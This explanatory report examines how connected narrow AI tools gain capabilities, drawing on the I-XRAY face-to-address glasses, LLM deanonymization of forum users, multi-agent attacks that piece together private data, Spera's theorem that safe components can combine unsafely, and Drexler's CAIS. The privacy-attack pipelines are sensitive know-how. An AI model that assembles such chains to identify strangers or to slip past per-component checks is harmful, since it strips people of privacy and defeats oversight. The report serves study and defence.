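# How Narrow AI Tools Combine into Broader Capabilities When People Connect Them

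## What is a narrow AI component, and what does a person do when connecting several?

A narrow AI tool does one bounded job, such as matching faces, searching records or putting a list in order. People often connect several such tools, using the output of one as the input of another. Together, the tools can do things that none of them can do alone. Police forces, immigration agencies and armies use these connected systems. People often say the systems stay safe because each part is limited and a person sits somewhere among the parts. Both reasons depend on terms that people use loosely, so this report defines them first.

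### The parts of a chain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a model or system that does one specific task or a few very similar ones. Its examples are software that ranks web search results, classifies animal species or plays chess. A narrow component is a tool like this used as one part of something larger. A more capable system also counts when it is used for only one task, such as a powerful chatbot that a company uses only to sort incoming mail into complaints and everything else.

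General-purpose models handle many kinds of task. The best known are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text. The same model can draft a letter to a landlord and then fix a spreadsheet formula.

A chain is a series of components in which each takes the previous one's output as its input. Suppose a park ranger wants to know where lynx are crossing the roads. A trail camera takes a photograph, and a species classifier, which contains no map, labels it "lynx, 81%". The ranger types "lynx" into a database of past sightings, gets forty locations, and pastes them into a mapping program. The program cannot read a photograph, but it can rank stretches of road by how many sightings are nearby. The ranger then puts up a warning sign on the stretch ranked first.

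The mapping program in that story is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends or ranks actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. A more familiar example is a car's navigation screen, which proposes a route while the driver steers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) contrasts a financial program that can only recommend trades with one that carries out trades worth millions of dollars. It makes the same distinction between software that suggests a diagnosis to a physician and software that gives the treatment through a connected medical device. The two programs in each pair could run the same calculation and differ only in whether a person or the software acts on the result.

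### Narrow in scope, sometimes very strong

A narrow AI component can be very good at its task. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) ranks it as superhuman at this task, more accurate than the most capable scientists. AlphaFold is still narrow because it can't do unrelated tasks, such as booking a train.

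Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, built the distinction into a scale. They grade depth (how well a system performs), breadth (the range of tasks it can perform) and autonomy separately. For depth, they compare a system with skilled adults. It is "competent" if it outperforms half of them, "expert" at 90%, "virtuoso" at 99%, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the example of AlphaGo, which is superhuman at the board game Go and not competent at anything else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the same scale but grade AlphaGo's depth one level lower, which doesn't affect its breadth.

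In the executive summary of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who argues against building AI that could replace people, separates autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). The chapter *Engineering the future* gives an example of each property alone: a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable, and AlphaGo is capable but narrow. AlphaFold is also capable but narrow. Aguirre reserves the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for systems that reach or pass top human levels on all three properties at once, and most of the essay's warnings are about those systems. Knowing that a component is narrow therefore isn't enough to judge how autonomous or capable it is.

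Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put numbers on this. They grade systems from 0 to 5 on several properties, among them autonomy, generality and what they call efficacy, which is how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people. They worked through four examples, some of them old by now:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 1 |
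| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car in the table does one family of tasks, driving and navigation, on public roads with nobody at the wheel. It is narrower than either chatbot and has the table's highest ratings for both autonomy and efficacy.

Narrowness is a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues list AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold, under general-purpose AI because people can adapt models of its kind to many other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped proteins. Morris and colleagues sort breadth into two bins, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose a ladder that runs from mastery of a single game to every cognitive task that humans do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, presents both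 schemes together. The ladder suits chains better because it leaves room to ask both what a component does in its present place and what else it could do if someone changed its instructions. For the mail-sorting chatbot, those answers are very different.

### Four jobs

The ranger does four different things in the lynx chain, and someone else could do any of them.

The ranger chose the tools and put them in order. The ranger had to recognize that photographs, old sightings and roads belonged together, because a species classifier alone doesn't show that a road map is relevant. The order matters too, because a ranger who started with the roads that have the most accidents and then looked for animals near them would be asking a different question with the same software.

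The ranger also translated between the tools. The classifier gave a name and a percentage, but the database accepts only a name, so the ranger left out the 81%, and every later step treats the lynx as a certainty. Translating between tools is often difficult. In large commercial systems, programmers do it in advance by writing code that joins the parts, sometimes a lot of it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the example of systems that recommend posts on social media. Machine-learning models power them, but the hand-written rules, user interface and other surrounding components can together run to about a million lines of code.

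Reviewing means checking whether a result is right before anyone relies on it. The ranger might open the photograph and notice that the animal labeled a lynx is a large house cat. A reviewer normally sees only what the tool puts forward, which limits the errors they can catch. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. A doctor can take the time to dismiss a false alert but has nothing to review when the tool misses a case.

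The last job is acting, which here means putting up the sign. This is where the chain affects people outside it.

In an old-fashioned town hall, different people can do these jobs. A clerk carries files on unpaid property tax from the assessor to the legal office and then to the bailiffs, along a route someone else set years ago. The clerk also translates, copying the owner's name and the file number onto a new cover sheet at each office because each one uses its own form. The clerk does not check the assessor's figures and has no authority to change them, and a bailiff eventually knocks on the owner's door. If the assessor valued the wrong house, the file will still reach the bailiffs with its paperwork in order, even though a person handled it at every stage.

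The same is true of the other people in the building. The bailiff acts without having reviewed anything, and whoever drew up the route may never have seen a file. Doing one job does not give a person the information, time or authority that the other jobs require.

Writers on AI oversight tend to mean one or two of these jobs without saying which. Bengio and colleagues define "human in the loop" as people keeping decision-making authority by reviewing and approving a system's actions before it carries them out. This definition covers reviewing and the power to veto actions, but it doesn't address who chose the tools or what information was lost between them.

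Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a looser notion. In what they call a "mediated" environment, an AI system can affect the outside world only through human intermediaries, so its output has no effect until a person interprets it, makes a decision or acts. Any one of these is enough, so a person who just copies the system's answer into a form and presses a button qualifies. In their grid, the efficacy grade of any system that can do more than observe is exactly one step lower when a person stands between it and the physical world than when it acts there directly. They present the grid as a rough first guide that needs refining, which is fair, but it lowers the grade by the same amount for a physician who thinks a diagnosis through again as for a clerk who types it in.

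Reddie, Stephenson and Lim (2026), in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, come closest to separating the jobs a person does when connecting tools, omitting only the choice of tools. In their view, analysis should often cover the whole arrangement of people and machines, because outcomes depend on how people interpret a model's outputs, work them into decisions and act on them.

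### When one of the parts is a general-purpose model

Many chains now include a general-purpose model as one link. The products that people think of as a single general AI are themselves assemblies. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that joined several models of different sizes to a chat window, content processing, web access and connections to other applications.

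It might seem that this makes the whole subject out of date. Why ask what narrow tools add up to, if one part of the chain is already broad? One reason is that breadth does not bring access. A language model has no view of a city's cameras or a hospital's records until somebody connects it to them, and what the chain can do still depends on that connection. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on where people put it and which tools they attach. Their own grades fit this. The chat-only ChatGPT and the tool-using Claude are level on generality, while Claude is a step higher on both autonomy and efficacy. (They are different models, so the tools cannot take all the credit.)

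A chain that includes a general-purpose model is no longer made up only of narrow parts, so its successes are poor evidence of what narrow parts can do on their own. The person's share of the work also changes. Language models handle messy text well, so they can take over much of the translating, and an orchestrator, which is software that picks the tools and passes results between them, can take over the choosing. The person may be left with only the reviewing and the acting.

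### The two assurances

The assurance that these systems stay safe is really two claims, and people can hold either without the other.

One view is that connecting limited tools produces a limited system. This is appealing because a chess program and a species classifier on the same computer still only play chess and name species. It also suits rule-makers, because tools are easier to inspect one at a time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that systems with little autonomy may need only simple governance, such as periodic review, since their actions are predictable and stay within narrow limits. They do not recommend applying this advice separately to each tool in a chain, and their remark about attached tools counts against doing so. An official who did could approve the entire chain with only light checks.

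Aguirre puts a lot of faith in limited tools but does not hold this claim either. The chapter on engineering describes composite systems in which no single component comes close to AGI, but the whole is highly general and capable. So Aguirre expects breadth to grow when people combine the parts, and in that account safety comes largely from human control rather than from limited breadth.

The other claim, that a person in the chain makes it safe, has wide support. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Aguirre on very little, and they regard "superintelligence" as an incoherent idea and see no need for drastic policy. But they too describe AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

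But Aguirre's version requires much more than a person's presence. People must be deeply and centrally involved and must not hand over the key decisions. Any part of the system that acts by itself must have a guarantee, by which Aguirre means a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. The chapter compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger, and people do get hurt by chainsaws, so calling a system a tool doesn't show that it is safe. Reddie, Stephenson and Lim add that a human in the loop is useful only if that person can exercise judgment. The town-hall clerk doesn't meet this condition because the clerk lacks authority. A reviewer with full authority can also fail to meet it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

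## How can connected tools do something none of them can do alone?

In September 2024 AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, two engineering students at Harvard, posted a video in which they approached strangers and talked to them as if they had met before. The students wore smart glasses with a camera, connected to software they had written. Their system, I-XRAY, could use a stranger's face to find the person's name, home address, phone number and a list of relatives. It had only a few parts, each with a job that is easy to describe, so it is a good example of how connected tools can do more than any one of them alone.

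### From a face to an address

The chain had five stages:

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Camera in the glasses | The scene in front of the wearer | Live video |
| Face detection | Live video | Still images of faces |
| Face search | An image of a face | Web pages showing the same face |
| Text extraction, by a language model | Text from those pages | A likely name and occupation |
| People search | A name | Address, phone number, relatives |

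No single stage takes a face and returns an address. The face search engine returns web pages, which might happen to show an address, but it doesn't search for addresses. The people search service has addresses but can't be searched by photograph. The language model is used between the two and has no records of its own to search.

One of the strangers was Kashif Hoda, who was waiting for a train near Harvard Square when Nguyen asked him for directions. A few minutes later Nguyen came back and asked whether he was the person who worked on minority issues for Muslims in India. Hoda worked in biotechnology, but he had once been a journalist and written about marginalized communities there. He learned what had happened a month later, when a friend saw the video. According to The Star's *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn't hard* (2024), a republished New York Times report,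 the system took a minute and a half and worked on about a third of the people the students tried it on, although the video made it look instant and reliable.

"All the tools were there," Nguyen told the newspaper. The glasses cost about $300 and the face search about $30 a month, according to Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future*. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* noted that large technology companies had refused to release glasses like these because of the dangers, but two students still assembled a pair from products already on sale.

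The students contributed four days of coding. They chose the tools and their order once, in advance, and their software then passed and translated data between the tools for every new face. In *I-XRAY*, their public statement, Nguyen and Ardayfio credited language models with making the process fully automatic. Without a language model, somebody would have to read the search results, work out which name belonged to the face, and type it into the people search. A patient person with a photograph could already do that by hand. The wearer of the glasses still chose whom to look at and what to do with the answer.

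Nguyen and Ardayfio did not release the code. They wrote that they had built the system to make people aware of what was possible, and they published a guide to removing oneself from face search and people search services. Henkel and Kremer (2024) reported in *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* that the two spent a month deciding whether to post even the video. Ardayfio reasoned that the people who might misuse such a tool were far fewer than the tens of millions who now knew it existed. His comparison leaves out how much harm each misuser could do. Withholding the code can't have delayed others for long, since it took four days to write and Ardayfio expected others to try to recreate it.

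Meta, which makes the students' glasses with Ray-Ban, replied that the system would work with any camera or phone. PimEyes, which runs the face search engine, blocked the students' accounts for breaking its terms. Its head said in Context's *Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?* that responsibility lies with whoever publishes the images, not with the search engines that index them. Meta is right that other cameras would work, but if each supplier takes responsibility only for its own product, nobody is responsible for the step from a face to an address.

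### Where the gain comes from

Connecting tools can help in several ways, and a particular chain may depend on only some of them. The most basic is that one tool's output has the right form to be another tool's input. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) mapped these matches in *TaskBench*, a test of how well language models handle jobs that need several tools. They took 23 kinds of AI tool from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and linked two tools wherever one's output type matched the other's input type. This gave 225 links, a little over two fifths of the possible ordered pairs. A second map, of 40 multimedia tools such as file downloaders and video editors, had 449 links, a little over a quarter of the possible pairs.

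Far fewer tools are worth connecting than can be connected. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, gathered 3,451 tools from an online marketplace and found that tools picked at random were mostly irrelevant to one another. To get sensible tasks, they had to pick tools from the same category or collection. A weather service and a football results service may both return text, but few people have a question that needs both. Someone has to know which connections are useful, and that was most of the invention in I-XRAY. Nguyen said, "We just had the idea to combine them together."

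Some tools can work together only if the output of one is converted into a form the other can use. I-XRAY's face search returned a jumble of web pages, but its people search needed a name, so the system depended on a language model to extract the name from those pages.

Connecting tools can also lower the cost of a task. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) presents a chain of tools that tries to identify the person behind an anonymous online account. A language model first extracts personal details from the account's posts, and a search tool compares them with a large set of candidate profiles. A model then reasons about the best candidates, and a final stage sets the confidence required before the system names anyone.

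The researchers tested the chain by matching accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. They set each method's threshold so that 99% of the matches it proposed were correct, then counted how many of the true matches it found. An older technique, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. The new chain found 4.4% when it stopped after the search stage and 45.1%, about ten times as many, when the reasoning stage was added.

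In a separate test, an AI agent with web access tried to identify 338 Hacker News users from descriptions of them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had all linked their accounts to their real identities before the researchers removed the links, so they were probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues don't think the models necessarily exceed what people can do, since a skilled investigator would recognize the same clues. But an investigator may need hours for each person, and few people are worth that much effort. The agent could attempt a thousand people for at most $4,000, so connecting the tools may make it practical to search a whole forum.

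Speed can matter for similar reasons. Hoda's train was pulling into the station when Nguyen came back, and a slower system would have identified him only after he had left. The students told Context that a company that controlled both the camera feed and the database could cut the time to ten seconds.

Chains of tools also work better when later results can change earlier choices. Qin and colleagues compared two methods of having ChatGPT solve tasks that required several tools. In the usual method, the model makes one call after another, and an early mistake can trap it, for example in repeating the same faulty call. In the second method, the model could read a tool's response, go back to an earlier point and try a different path. This method completed complex tasks that the first could not, using the same tools. Part of the improvement may come simply from more attempts.

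I-XRAY's stages ran in one direction, from the camera to the address, but the students supplied some feedback themselves. When Nguyen asked Hoda about his work in India, the answer confirmed that the system had found the right man.

### When a result needs several things at once

Some results require combining several ingredients that each look harmless alone. This source of new capability is the hardest to notice when inspecting tools one at a time.

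Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It came on two diskettes and gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex. Many states were collecting hospital records and passing them on without names, but often with the same ZIP code, birth date and sex beside the diagnosis. Anyone who matched the two files on those three facts could put names to diagnoses. Sweeney found the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, this way, as AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, the page of a project that Sweeney leads, recounts. (Governments now join records on a far larger scale, which a later section covers.)

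The method works because a combination can be rare even when every part of it is common. Cambridge's five ZIP codes, the two sexes and the 36,500 birth dates in a century make 365,000 combinations, but the city had only 54,805 voters. Using the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and birth date together were likely to be unique for 87% of people in the United States. The figure fell to 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and to 18% with the county.

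Golle's later study, *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used the 2000 census and got a lower figure, 63%. Naming a person who is unique in one file also requires a second file that contains the name. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, describes a test in which Sweeney's team tried to identify 579 volunteers who had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex to a public genetics project. The team named 241 of them, or 42%.

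In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) formally models AI systems in which some results require several capabilities at once. Each capability, such as searching for flights or reading a customer's bill, is a node. A rule has a set of prerequisites, S, and a set of results, T. It fires only when everything in S is present, and then everything in T becomes available. Capabilities don't get used up, so the system keeps every one it gains.

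The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can eventually reach from A. We compute it in steps, starting with C₀ = A. Each step adds the results of every rule whose prerequisites are all in the current set, giving C₁, C₂ and so on, until a step adds nothing new.

Spera illustrates this with software that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, understanding the customer's request and reading their profile. The first round adds flight search, hotel search and a visa check. The second adds price comparison, which needs the profile and both searches. After five rounds the system has all twelve capabilities in the example. The last one added is a discounted package, which needs the flight booking, the hotel booking and the insurance quote.

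A starting set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains none that someone has marked as forbidden. Spera's main theorem is that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe, and an example with three capabilities is enough to prove it.

The capabilities are u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f.

- Let A contain only u₁. The rule can't fire without u₂, so cl(A) = {u₁}, and A is safe.
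- Let B contain only u₂. The rule can't fire without u₁, so cl(B) = {u₂}, and B is safe.
- The union of A and B contains both u₁ and u₂. The rule fires, the closure is {u₁, u₂, f}, and the union is unsafe.

In I-XRAY, u₁ could be finding a person's name from their face, u₂ finding an address from a name, and f finding a stranger's address from their face.

Spera adds that this can't happen if every rule has a single prerequisite. Anything the system reaches then traces back, one rule at a time, to one starting capability. That capability belongs to A or B, so if the union reaches f, A or B could already reach it alone.

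This argument assumes that A and B operate under the same rules from the start, but connected tools often don't. Suppose the nodes are pieces of information (a photograph, a name, an address) and the tools are the rules. One company's tool turns a photograph into a name, and another's turns a name into an address. Neither company alone can get from the photograph to the address, but together they can, even though each step has only one prerequisite. Safe parts can therefore make an unsafe whole when people pool tools whose outputs and inputs match, as well as through joint prerequisites.

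### What the theorem leaves open

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians worked out how rules of this kind behave in the 1970s, and security researchers have studied for decades how someone can combine permissions to get access that no single permission gives. In a follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) proved that the framework is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a logic language that database researchers have long studied. Their methods for updating an answer after a small change can therefore show what happens when someone adds a tool. The new part, according to Spera, is applying the mathematics to AI systems that people assemble from separately checked parts.

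To use the framework, somebody has to write a complete list of capabilities, rules and forbidden outcomes. A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), shows how much depends on that list. In it, Spera models a telephone company's customer service with twelve capabilities and six rules. Two capabilities are forbidden: changing a customer's payment details and exporting account data in bulk. Spera presents a billing agent, a service agent and a payment agent as safe separately but dangerous when combined.

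But by the paper's rules, none of the three agents is safe. All of them can classify what a customer wants and look up the customer's record. Classifying what the customer wants unlocks reading bills, and the two abilities together unlock reading payment records. Reading bills and payment records then unlocks the bulk export. Each agent can therefore reach a forbidden outcome alone, so the example doesn't illustrate the theorem.

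Changing a rule or two would fix the example, which is a little worrying, because it means the verdict on whether an agent is safe depends on a line or two of a handwritten list. This list was short enough to check by hand, but a real system could have thousands of entries, and some of the important ones may involve tools that belong to other people. A people search company listing its own capabilities, for example, would have little reason to include anything about faces.

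The main paper has another mistake. Spera claims to prove that capabilities bring diminishing returns, meaning that adding one to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set. The three-capability example contradicts this. Starting from nothing, adding u₁ or u₂ alone brings one capability, but adding both brings three, because f comes with them. So u₂ adds two capabilities to a system that already has u₁, instead of one. Joint prerequisites can produce increasing returns, which is why they are easy to miss when looking at one part at a time. The error undermines the guarantees that Spera derives from diminishing returns, including one for a quick method of choosing which capabilities to add. It doesn't affect the proof about safe sets.

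Spera examined 900 records of AI systems working through tasks with several tools and found at least one joint prerequisite in 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The records came from two benchmarks, ToolBench (made by Qin and colleagues), where the rate was 47.4%, and TaskBench, where it was 36.5%. An automatic rule identified the joint prerequisites in ToolBench, and two people who labeled a tenth of the sample by hand agreed well. Spera planned to repeat the analysis on two other benchmarks, but those results were still pending.

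Language models, not users, came up with the tasks in these multi-tool records, which Spera calls real. ChatGPT wrote the tasks in ToolBench from combinations of tools that the researchers gave it. For TaskBench, Shen and colleagues sampled patterns from their tool maps and had GPT-4 write a request to fit each one. Spera used the branching patterns, where one tool can depend on several earlier ones, so the 36.5% partly reflects how the benchmark's makers chose their samples.

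Most joint prerequisites are harmless, such as a holiday package that needs both a flight and a hotel. The 42.6% is the share of tasks in two benchmarks that had this structure, not the share of combinations that lead to something forbidden. Spera acknowledges that the figure doesn't show that any safety incident occurred in a working product. The theorem establishes that safe parts can combine to produce something forbidden, but learning how often they do would take evidence from systems in use.

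Spera works at Minerva CQ, a California company, and has a provisional patent on methods for checking safety with this framework. Spera therefore has a commercial interest in persuading people that checking components isn't enough. This is a reason to be somewhat careful with the benchmark figures and business claims, but not with the three-capability proof, which anyone can verify in a minute.

That small proof shows that connecting limited parts doesn't always produce a limited system, contrary to a common assurance about narrow tools. Some combinations are safe, but approving each part separately can't establish that. Auditors might use the closure to examine a whole system, which is a topic for the later discussion of laws and safety tests.

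### Releases that are safe one at a time

Privacy researchers encountered this problem long before people started connecting AI agents, and they made more progress on it. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of two hospitals in the same city. Each publishes patient records without names and makes the remaining details less precise, so that every patient belongs to a group whose members look the same. Each group has at least four patients at the first hospital and at least six at the second.

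Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in a certain ZIP code and recently visited both hospitals. In the first hospital's data, she could be any of four patients, who have AIDS, heart disease or a viral infection. In the second, she could be any of six, who have AIDS, tuberculosis, flu or cancer. Only AIDS is on both lists, so the employer knows her diagnosis. Each hospital followed its rule, and neither had to know that the other was publishing anything. Ganta and colleagues also tried this kind of attack on two census databases and found that several standard ways of blurring records were vulnerable.

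They also showed that some methods hold up. Differential privacy adds carefully measured randomness to whatever an organization publishes, so that the result would look almost the same with or without any one person's record. Its protection survives when someone combines several releases or adds outside information the publishers didn't anticipate. It weakens with each release, but by an amount that people can calculate. Safe parts can therefore stay safe together, depending on what "safe" means for each part, and researchers chose a definition for differential privacy that can survive combination. Nothing on Spera's list of forbidden capabilities works like this, because a system either reaches a capability or it doesn't.

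*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyzes AI agents that work in sequence, each with a limit on how much its output may reveal about its own private data. It finds that the whole sequence can leak far more than those limits suggest, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested something similar. The experiment divided invented records among several AI agents. One agent might have the names that matched customer numbers, another a list of what each customer had bought, and a third the links between products and health conditions in insurance claims. An attacking agent then questioned them one by one. In one scenario, it could combine their answers to work out that a customer named John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, was monitoring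 himself for heart trouble, even though no single agent had that information.

When the defending agents used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the attacker succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan, including which agents to ask and in what order. Nguyen and Ardayfio had to work that out themselves.

Patil and colleagues then tried two defenses. In one, each agent tried to guess the questioner's intent before answering. The agents blocked 89–97% of the sensitive questions but also treated some innocent ones as suspicious, and success on harmless tasks fell from 64–76% with ordinary reasoning to 53–62%. In the other defense, the agents shared their records of past questions, and any agent could veto an answer. They blocked 86–90% of the sensitive questions and still completed 66–70% of the harmless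 tasks. The two hospitals in Alice's case had no such arrangement, and each published its data without checking what the other had released.

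## Could connected narrow systems amount to general intelligence?

Each chain described so far gained an ability or two, such as finding someone's address from their face. Some researchers think that a large enough collection of connected tools could do any intellectual task that a person can. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this idea at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which calls such a collection Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

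At the time, people who worried about very capable AI mostly pictured a single agent that learns, plans, improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Drexler thought this picture was modeled too closely on human minds. He proposed looking instead at what AI systems do for people and how people develop them.

### From services to general intelligence

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person who wants a letter translated, or it may be another program. In a self-driving car, for example, the software that recognizes pedestrians serves the software that steers. Large services usually rely on smaller ones, and some services only coordinate others.

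An adult who has never flown a plane or filled in a tax return still counts as generally intelligent, because they could learn to do both. Drexler therefore equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A person does this by learning, but a software company can do it by building a separate program, without having to change the tools it builds with. So developing new services can itself be a service, made up of tasks such as working out what the client wants, suggesting designs, testing the result and fixing it once people use it.

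Drexler expected software to take over those jobs gradually. His argument is short:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research.

AI would then help improve AI, faster and faster, without any single program rewriting itself. The whole collection, which Drexler calls a "pool of functionality", would have the general ability.

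He also sketched how the pool might find the right service for a job. The system describes each task and each service with a list of numbers, a vector, and picks the service whose vector points in nearly the same direction as the task's. One common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

Here t is the task's vector, s is the service's, and |t| and |s| are their lengths. In a toy example, the first number is how much a job involves language and the second is how much it involves images. Describing a photograph might be (3, 4), a captioning service (4, 3) and a translation service (5, 0). The captioning service scores 24/25, or 0.96, and the translation service 15/25, or 0.6, so the system calls the captioning service. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers in each vector. Drexler cites a method that could find the hundred closest matches among more than ten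 million vectors within milliseconds.

In this picture, each service is a tile covering part of the space of possible tasks. If a task falls into a gap between tiles, a slower service that uses more resources trains a new service to fill it. If that fails, a full research and development system takes over. An auditor could work out everything allowed by the fixed lists of capabilities and rules in the previous section, but could not do this for a collection that builds its own new parts, because there is no complete list to start from.

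Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. A collection of systems that can supply any service, including ones it does not yet offer, is general by definition. It remains uncertain whether anyone can build such a collection out of limited parts, and whether it could compete with a single system that does everything.

People set the goals in Drexler's account. He expected armies and companies to hand over tactical decisions where reaction time matters, but to keep strategic ones, because strategy is slower and the stakes are higher, people can evaluate the advice they get, and senior decision-makers rarely give up authority voluntarily. If time ran short, he suggested, a leader could scan a menu of excellent options and quickly pick one by instinct. That leader would still have the authority to decide but would barely review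 the options.

### Why this might be safer than one agent

Drexler's favorite example is translation. A translation system could contain more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has, but its job would end once it had used that knowledge to translate a text. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, imagined a superintelligent Google Translate that could handle multilingual puns but was still just a translation app. A system with a small job that ends has no use for extra money, computers or time, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal might try to get all three.

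Building a system from separate components also has engineering advantages. Developers can test a component before they install it, and they can limit what information it receives, what it remembers and how much computing power it uses. They can keep the finished product separate from the system that built it, so that the product stays the same after testing. They can also have one component propose a plan and another look for faults in it. Drexler stresses that this check needs diverse systems, because similar ones are likely to miss the same faults.

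In his chapter on risks, Drexler warned that advanced services could help bad actors, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. People could also use the services to build the kind of agent he hoped to make unnecessary, and he thought they probably would unless somebody actively stopped them.

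### Richard Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, presents the main objection to Drexler's model as a dilemma. If each service is very powerful, it's hard to make sure that even one is safe, but if each is weak, it's hard to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Much of the answer depends on whether large tasks can be divided cleanly into smaller ones. Ngo's example was his own essay on Drexler's ideas. Writing it meant keeping an overall impression of those ideas in mind, revising that impression along the way, and drawing on varied background knowledge. It isn't obvious how an "understanding" service would pass all that to a "writing" service. Ngo accepted that an AI might well have parts inside it, but expected parts that emerged from training to outperform parts that people had specified, because people don't know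 what the best ones look like. Calling those parts services wouldn't rule out dangerous goals, since each lobe of the human brain would also count as a service, and a brain can still pursue such goals.

Even a working system of services would need something to coordinate it. A coordinator that can combine services for any new task needs broad knowledge of the world and may have to carry out long plans, so it starts to resemble the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would reply that the coordinator could also consist of bounded services. That reply would still leave open whether such a system could compete.

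Ngo also expected companies to remove people for the sake of efficiency. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice adds nothing, and the company might end up giving the whole system a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. (A later section covers whether people will keep such roles.)

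They agreed on much else. Ngo thought that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. For instance, a program could learn from court documents to do most of a lawyer's work without understanding law as lawyers do. Ngo also thought that a superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent.

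### What the report didn't foresee

Drexler wrote before the first widely known large language models. He described generality in the AI of the time as "a challenge, not a default," and found it difficult to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalize across all human knowledge. Within a few years, companies were selling models that could translate, write code, summarize reports and answer medical questions.

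*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a retrospective posted on the EA Forum and the Alignment Forum more than four years after the report, argued that the report's biggest gap concerned how models are trained. The report had left the impression that developers would train a separate model for each task, starting with the cheapest. Developers instead train one foundation model on a wide range of material and then adapt it to particular jobs at little extra cost.

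The retrospective illustrates the difference with invented prices. Suppose that automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion, whereas a foundation model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. For k tasks, the totals in trillions of dollars are:

- separate models: k
- one shared model: 0.999 + 0.001k

Automating a single task costs $1 trillion with either a separate model or a shared foundation model. For a hundred tasks, separate models cost $100 trillion, while the shared model costs about $1.1 trillion. With a shared model, automation would come much more suddenly than Drexler's account suggested, because whoever pays to automate the first task has already paid most of the cost of automating the rest. Only a few firms could afford the foundation model.

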